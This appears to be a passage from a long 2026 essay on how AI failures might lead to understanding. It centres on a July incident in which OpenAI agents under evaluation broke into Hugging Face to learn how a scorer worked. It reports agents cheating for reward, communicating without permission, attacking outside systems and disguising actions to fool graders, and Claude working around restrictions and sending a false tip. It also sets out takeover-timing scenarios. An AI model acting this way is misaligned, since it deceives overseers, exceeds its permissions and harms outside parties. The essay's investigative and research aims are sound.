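Other developers began to disclose their own failures. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false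 tip* (2026) reports that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

That was a sensible precaution, but it makes the tests less realistic, since many customers' agents have internet access. Unless Anthropic can build a convincing imitation of the internet, it will know less about how its models behave online. OpenAI faced the same conflict when it locked away the model that had led the July attack, because nobody could then question the model about what it had done.

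### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published reports on 26 August. OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: cheating for reward, refusal to give up on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives good evidence that impossible tasks played a role. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

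The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI's staff used AI to search the records of past training and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits systems and that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common. Training had rewarded such behaviour in some cases, so OpenAI infers that the rewards strengthened the habit. That is plausible, but the model also became more capable over the same period, and a more capable model may find more ways around its restrictions regardless of what training rewards. OpenAI cannot separate the two explanations using the records of a single training history.

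In one informative experiment, OpenAI gave models the same kind of test with the instructions and software that its customers' models get. The tendency to attack outside systems fell, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This identifies a way to suppress the behaviour but doesn't explain where the tendency came from.

The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. It also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and not, as news reports had said, to steal the answers. They had found a way to produce answers within hours,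 but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that.

This is a new understanding of the episode, but it is based largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not always reflect why they acted as they did. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had produced about 5% of the activity in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

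The transcripts were not entirely reliable. In at least 7% of them, agents had deliberately disguised some of their actions, apparently as small tests of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI states in its technical report that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors see, so the disguised actions may have affected some records and not others. Unlike broken steel, an AI agent can disguise the evidence of its own failure, so investigators of future AI failures may first have to establish that their evidence is genuine.

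The largest omission was how the behaviour had arisen in training and how to correct it, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to examine. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they also did not assess OpenAI's planned remedies. They could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the activity.

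### Retraining a model without the suspect data

METR had described a more thorough kind of investigation on 28 July, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had strengthened the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests an ablation, in which researchers retrain a model without part of the data and see what changes.

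Suppose that researchers suspect a set of training tasks, S. They start two copies of a model from the same saved point, train one on everything and the other without S, and put both through the same new situations. Then

effect of S = failure rate with all the data − failure rate without S

They should replace S with an equal amount of harmless work, or the second copy might behave differently just because it had less training. They should also repeat each run, since chance alone makes trained models differ.

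OpenAI's report suggests two possible causes: tasks on which cheating had earned a reward, and practice working with other agents, which may have taught the model to seek help where it was not allowed to. Researchers could test both with four versions of the training. The failure rates below are invented to show how researchers would interpret the results.

| Left out of training | If rewarded cheating is the main cause | If either suspect is enough by itself |
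|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Tasks that rewarded cheating | 5% | 39% |
| Practice with other agents | 38% | 38% |
| Both | 4% | 3% |

In the last column, anyone who removed one suspected cause at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. With 400 trials of each version, chance would typically shift a rate of 40% by about two and a half percentage points, so a fall to 5% would be convincing, but a fall to 38% could easily be chance.

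Such an experiment could also help settle a dispute about the July attack. Some people see it as an engineering failure, caused by a leaky test environment and broken tasks. *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rejects that view and argues that better containment does not make the agents inside it safe. If a model that had not been rewarded for cheating in training stayed within bounds in the same leaky environment, the training would have been a cause too. If it broke out just as often, the engineering explanation would be more convincing.

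Follow-up work can also prevent false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a harmful action does not by itself show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. Researchers found a harmless explanation for most of the past cases they examined closely.

A successful ablation would identify what made the difference in one model, as Bache's experiments did for particular causes of boiler explosions. It would not provide a theory, because it would not show what had changed inside the network. Still, if the share of rewarded cheating drives the failure rate, researchers should be able to forecast the next model's rate from its training data and check the forecast. They could also compare the weights of the two versions, which would give interpretability researchers a much better starting point than one finished model.

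Nobody has reported running this experiment on the model that led the July attack. OpenAI's published account relies on old training records, and the company stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July. Repeating a large training run is very expensive, and one of the versions would be dangerous by design. Researchers could reduce the cost by starting from a checkpoint saved late in training or by using a smaller model, but a smaller model might never show the behaviour.

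Experiments of this kind have worked on other behaviours, as with Google's comparison run without the accidental penalty on reasoning. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on tasks that they could pass by cheating, and found that learning to cheat also made the models more deceptive and more willing to sabotage research. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable, the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, although the models cheated as much as before. The effect of learning to cheat may therefore depend partly on whether the model treats cheating as forbidden. This result came from ordinary research eight months before the July attack, and it is closer to an explanation than anything published about the attack.

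Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research team, says in *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the problem is "not something you can solve overnight." OpenAI is already training new models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. This training targets the suspected causes and may well work, but without the comparison runs OpenAI cannot be sure that those are the real causes.

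Outsiders cannot make a developer carry out new training runs. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who point out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and examine the systems involved. Such a body could reconstruct what happened more easily than why it happened, unless it could also order new training runs or pay for them.

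### How much was due to the July attack?

Some responses, such as the lawsuit and OpenAI's new test environments, clearly followed from the attack, but others had more than one cause. LaCasse cites reports that the Senate negotiators were responding largely to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned on 8 September and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. California's two new laws on outside assessors and auditors began as bills in 2025, so the attack can at most have helped them pass.

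Pressure had been rising for months. In May METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents at major developers had acted against their users' intentions, and *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the report, urged Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 4 June (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Nolan notes that Anthropic was already arguing in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development, almost exactly what the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" said in July. METR had tested Anthropic's monitoring in March, seven months before the results of the similar exercise at OpenAI appeared.

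The May report covered the same kind of misbehaviour across several companies, but it named no outside victim and drew far less attention than the July break-in at Hugging Face. A known victim and a dramatic story seem to have mattered more to politicians than the number of cases. This comparison is rough because the break-in was also larger and more serious than the earlier incidents, and politicians in September were responding to both.

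It is too early to judge the effect on theory. Suppose every failure of this kind led to a new theory after an average of five years, and the theory had the same chance of arriving in each month until it came. The chance of seeing it within five months would be only about 8%. Its absence in December 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against the claim that salient failures produce understanding. Funding provides little evidence yet either. METR announced on 14 August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million, partly to investigate incidents, but it had raised them over the previous six months, most of which were before the attack.

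At this early stage, it is easier to see whether anyone is gathering the evidence a theory would need. The weights of the model that led the attack are in restricted storage at OpenAI, which could still run the missing experiment or let outsiders run it.

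## Would an AI disaster come in time to learn from?

Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, nobody has published a tested explanation of how training led OpenAI's agents to behave as they did. A worse failure might force developers to find one. But that failure would have to come before any disaster that humanity couldn't recover from, people would have to recognise what it meant, and researchers would have to finish their work before newer models made it obsolete. If, for illustration, each of these steps had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all three would happen about a third of the time.

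### Hoping for a disaster people can survive

The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the heads of the leading AI companies admit that the risk to humanity is enormous. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he recalls one of them saying the outlook was so grim that a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate".

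The remark is second-hand and Russell didn't name the executive, but treaties followed quickly after Chernobyl, which makes it plausible as a prediction about rules. Chernobyl gives less reason to expect understanding to come as quickly, since a good account of the reactor's flaws came years after the treaties. Russell wants governments to decide now, rather than after a disaster, how much risk of each kind of harm they will accept.

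In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against relying on any such event. They want to halt frontier AI development, and their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A superintelligence that wanted to defeat humanity would wait until it could succeed, and afterwards nobody would be able to learn from the mistake. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and the survivors would probably draw the wrong lesson from it.

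For example, a terrorist might use AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that even a clear warning would be enough. They say the mere possibility that Covid-19 came from a laboratory accident should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most such research continued.

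They add that engineers can learn from a failure only if they are already close to success. In 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its three crew members. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaking coolant pipe, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions NASA sent to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers can't find a specific fault like the worn wire, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

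This claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares made in August 2025, is now a little too strong, because Anthropic's researchers have since traced some wider misbehaviour in models to learning to cheat.

The best reply to the claim that there would be no warning is that AI systems may gain abilities in an order that leads to early, visible failures. To take power from people, an AI would need to win, to hide its intentions, and to judge whether it would win. If it learns to hide and to judge first, its first visible attempt will succeed, but if it becomes a strong hacker while it is still a poor judge of its chances, it may try too early and fail in public. Current models are very good at some things and bad at others, which makes early failures more likely. Developers also retrain and replace models often, so a model that expected to lose its aims in the next round of training might make an attempt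 even with a poor chance of success.

The evidence so far is mixed. The July agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power, but they acted rashly and left a long record. But models have also become better at recognising tests, which would help a model hide its intentions. Survivable failures will probably continue for some time, but nobody knows how long.

### Who recognises a warning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether an incident was a narrow escape or a minor bug that the developer can patch.

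Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people treated them as a joke and set some to music. Gwern compares this to adults laughing when a small child threatens to kill someone. The adults laugh because they know nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about AI.

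Even a disaster that killed many people could be hard to interpret. Campaigners for a pause in AI development imagine a system that controls the equipment in intensive-care wards and lets several thousand patients die to reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. By the time investigators establish the cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

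The LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. The most useful question they disagreed on was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to only 1%.

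Probability theory gives a way to see how much this depends on what people believed beforehand. If odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, then

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

A rise from 0.1% to 1% implies that the evidence has a strength of about 10. An official who started at 10% and gave the finding the same weight would end at about 53%, and so would think catastrophe more likely than not, while the first official would still think it very unlikely. Three independent findings of this strength would bring even the official who started at 0.1% to about 50%. But a sceptic who regards every finding as a bug that developers have already fixed will give the later ones a strength close to 1, and will hardly change their mind.

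People also look to one another before they act. Grace (2021) examines Yudkowsky's earlier claim that there is no "fire alarm" for advanced AI. On this view, an alarm mainly lets people leave the building without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too. The July attack had a somewhat similar effect on the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Many of them were already worried, which supports the view that an event mainly warns people who are prepared for it.

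Gwern's argument also suggests a remedy. If a warning is a conclusion, governments can agree on it beforehand by writing down which events count and how they will respond. For instance, a legislature could decide that whenever an agent breaks into an outside company's computers, investigators will get access to the agent's training data and enough computing power to test the suspected causes. Companies would still argue about whether an event met the definition, but they would find it harder to dismiss it as a minor bug.

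### Acting without a disaster

Some people who fear AI catastrophe think governments don't need to see a disaster before acting. They argue that politicians could wait to deal with boilers and asbestos because these mostly threatened other people's lives, whereas an AI that could kill everyone would kill politicians too. They expect that once politicians understand this, governments will take AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Their favourite precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one.

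Leaders recognised the danger of nuclear weapons, but they responded by building them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament but could not agree on how to achieve it. They signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. Leaders who fear a technology may want it before their rivals have it, and US senators from both parties already worry that strict rules on AI would help China.

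A more modest argument is easier to defend, which is that people may need a vivid warning but not necessarily a real disaster. A realistic film or scenario about AI might have the kind of effect that *Alice, a Fight for Life* had on Britain's asbestos rules. The danger is that a film can frighten people about the wrong thing.

Politicians can pass a ban within months, whatever alarms them, but they can't produce a theory by passing a law. A ban or pause could give researchers more time to develop one, if someone also funded the work.

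### When small failures come to seem normal

A series of small failures can make people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. Each time an organisation breaks a safety norm and nothing terrible happens, the practice seems more acceptable, until people no longer see it as a violation. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process.

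In the years before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers saw damage to the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage seem more tolerable. NASA originally had to show that a launch was safe, but by January 1986 engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that it was unsafe. The shuttle had flown 24 missions without losing one. Even if those flights had been identical, independent trials, that record would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 12%. The record was also a poor guide to a launch after a freezing night, because no earlier shuttle had launched in such cold.

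At Boeing, the drift occurred during the design of the 737 MAX. The company fitted larger engines to its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, then corrected their effect on handling with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations, but engineers gave it more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and somebody judged each change acceptable. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A faulty sensor led to a crash in October 2018, and another 737 MAX crashed in the same way five months later.

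Yudkowsky and Soares offer American aviation, which has fewer than one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours, as a model of learning from accidents. Even an industry with that record can fail to act in time. After the first crash, investigators had wreckage, flight recorders and a century of theory about flight, yet the aircraft stayed in service until the second crash killed more people.

Barkett and colleagues trace such drift to four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from past success, divisions within an organisation that stop warnings from reaching the people in charge, and regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee. They see all four in AI development. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and railways.

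Their three main cases (the third is Three Mile Island) can't show how often drift ends in disaster, because they chose all three from among the best-documented failures. They also admit that the evidence on AI would fit companies that were sensibly learning from experience, and that "consistency is not proof". To tell learning from drift, they suggest studying how companies revise their safety policies. The revisions should follow new safety evidence if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting.

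Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause looks more like drift by this test, because Jared Kaplan justified it by pointing to competitors. But a single revision can't establish a pattern. That would require comparing the dates of many revisions at several companies with the dates of rival releases and safety incidents.

Frequent failures can help people understand a technology if someone collects the cases. When hundreds of welded ships fractured, a board gathered the cases so researchers could compare them. If nobody has to investigate small AI failures, staff will get used to them. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one pilots use, and new evidence of safety before each wider release of a model. They warn that a large enough AI failure may be impossible to recover from and too unclear for investigators to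 explain, so people may never be able to learn from it as they did from *Challenger*.

### Abandonment and secrecy

A failure could also end the research that would have explained it. Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Frank Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, says the *Hindenburg* fire made the airship "a dead technology from that point on" and warns that AI runs a real risk of a similar moment. If customers and investors abandoned AI, much of the money for studying neural networks would go too.

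The Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), an announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, describes AI researchers as inventing a new field of experiments to understand systems like ChatGPT. A new field has few permanent posts and little money of its own, so it could disappear quickly.

People have invested too much money in AI to abandon it altogether, but a partial retreat could be worse for understanding it. Airships disappeared when companies stopped flying them, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it after its developer closes and the researchers who studied it move on.

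Secrecy seems a more likely outcome, and there is already plenty of it. METR spent months studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal data that outsiders had never been given before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

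After a disaster, a government might have an even stronger reason for secrecy. A precise account of how training produces an agent that attacks other people's computers would help developers avoid making one, but it would also help anyone who wanted to make one. Officials might let only a few approved researchers see the account. Those researchers could still make progress, but far fewer people could find their mistakes or build on their work.

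### How fast AI changes while people respond

Even if people read a failure correctly and investigate it openly, AI will keep changing while they work. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks now double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, then after m months

growth in the time horizon = 2^(m/3.6)

The table applies this rate to the time that some earlier responses took.

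| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Two conventions after Chernobyl | 5 months | 2.6 times |
| EU AI Act, from becoming law to full enforcement for general-purpose models | 2 years | About 100 times |
| Better welded hulls, 1943–46 | 3 years | About 1,000 times |
| Fracture mechanics, 1943–57 | 14 years | About 100 trillion times |

The leading public models can now complete tasks of up to about 27 hours half the time. At this rate of growth, that would rise to about 70 hours in five months and about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work, in two years. In fourteen years it would reach about 340 billion years, roughly 25 times the age of the universe. The last figure is absurd, so the table should not be read as a forecast. This exponential trend will slow down at some point, but nobody knows when.

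Small errors in the doubling time also compound. ErnestScribbler found a margin of at most 10% in METR's earlier data. With a 10% margin, growth over two years could be anywhere from about 67 to 170 times.

A hundredfold longer time horizon doesn't mean a hundredfold greater ability, since Fithian found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. METR also cautions that its human times come from people who know about as little of the project as a new employee would, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

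Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. According to Naam, the length of real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR did find similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but from very different starting points.

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can reach and what it tends to do, as well as on its time horizon. A less capable model in control of a power grid could do more harm than a more capable one with no connection to the outside world. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target far less often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. So the table doesn't show how much more harm an AI could do by the time a law or a theory is ready, but it suggests that the models in use by then may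 be very different from the one that failed.

### Can AI develop the theory itself?

An optimist can reply that AI will do the research, so the old timetables no longer apply. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this a serious argument. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The solution proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, roughly a century of work for a single agent. If the missing theory of neural networks needed only a proof, AI might supply it within weeks.

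Some of the work may be like that, since theorists can state precise conjectures about the simplified networks that learning mechanics studies. But the Navier–Stokes problem had an exact statement long before the agents began, and a computer could check their proof. Nobody has written an equally exact statement of what would count as explaining why an agent breaks rules.

Once Irwin had defined the stress intensity factor in fracture mechanics, other people could prove things about it and calculate it for new shapes. It was harder to see that, of all the quantities an engineer could measure near a crack, this is the one that predicts whether a plate will break. An AI that is excellent at proving theorems could still produce correct results about a quantity that has no bearing on how AI models behave.

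Proving a theorem can also take originality. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents a completely new construction. AI can therefore invent new mathematical objects, but in this case the conjecture provided a test of whether the invention worked.

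*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. According to the paper, fuzzy tasks are more common in research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) than in research on capability. A developer who wants a more capable model can train it, measure its score, adjust the training and repeat. An alignment researcher can't observe beforehand whether a model will misbehave in real use, and has to infer it from tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker systems.

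Some evidence suggests that AI can help with alignment when the goal is measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested AI systems on ten known kinds of failure and compared them with 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. It found that AI systems could mitigate such failures, but the finding applies only to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The experiment didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks, and the best researchers at AI companies might have done better than the 28 people. The finding is also about safety practice rather than understanding, because a researcher can reduce a failure without learning why it happens.

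Models are also getting better at judgement. Newsroom America reports that, by METR's standard, newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were clearly below it. The newer models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year's progress on one fuzzy task is encouraging, but it doesn't show that models can choose the right concepts for a new science.

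Researchers could make part of that choice easier to check by asking AI agents to propose quantities that might explain a network's behaviour, then scoring each proposal by how well it predicts networks the agents haven't seen. This would suit the learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues propose. The approach has already worked for human theorists studying loss, as in the formula Cagnetta and colleagues derived. To apply it to rule-breaking, someone would first have to build realistic test situations and decide which actions break a rule.

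People would also have to understand the result well enough to use it. In one encouraging case, an internal Anthropic model produced a proof that refuted two long-standing assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof. Researchers might need to do the same with an AI's theory of neural networks, especially if the theory was also supposed to explain that AI.

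The same AI labour can also speed up capability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

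AI helps theory gain on capability only if it speeds up theory more. If it speeds up both equally, a useful theory will arrive sooner, but models will be as advanced by then as they would have been without AI's help. Suppose that the theory would take ten years without AI. If AI doubles the pace of both, researchers will finish in five years, but models will have made ten years' progress at the old rate. If AI doubles the pace of capability but speeds up theory by only 20%, researchers will need more than eight years, and models will make almost 17 years' progress in that time.

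If capability research runs short of computing power, extra AI labour could still help theory after it had stopped helping capability much, because theory depends less on computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but that a shortage could still do so later.

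Whether AI agents work on theory would depend on who controls their labour. A company with 10,000 capable agents has to choose whether they work on its next model or on a theory of the last one, and it can measure progress on the next model much more easily. Governments and foundations could pay for agents to work on theory, but those agents would also need access to the models the theory is meant to explain.
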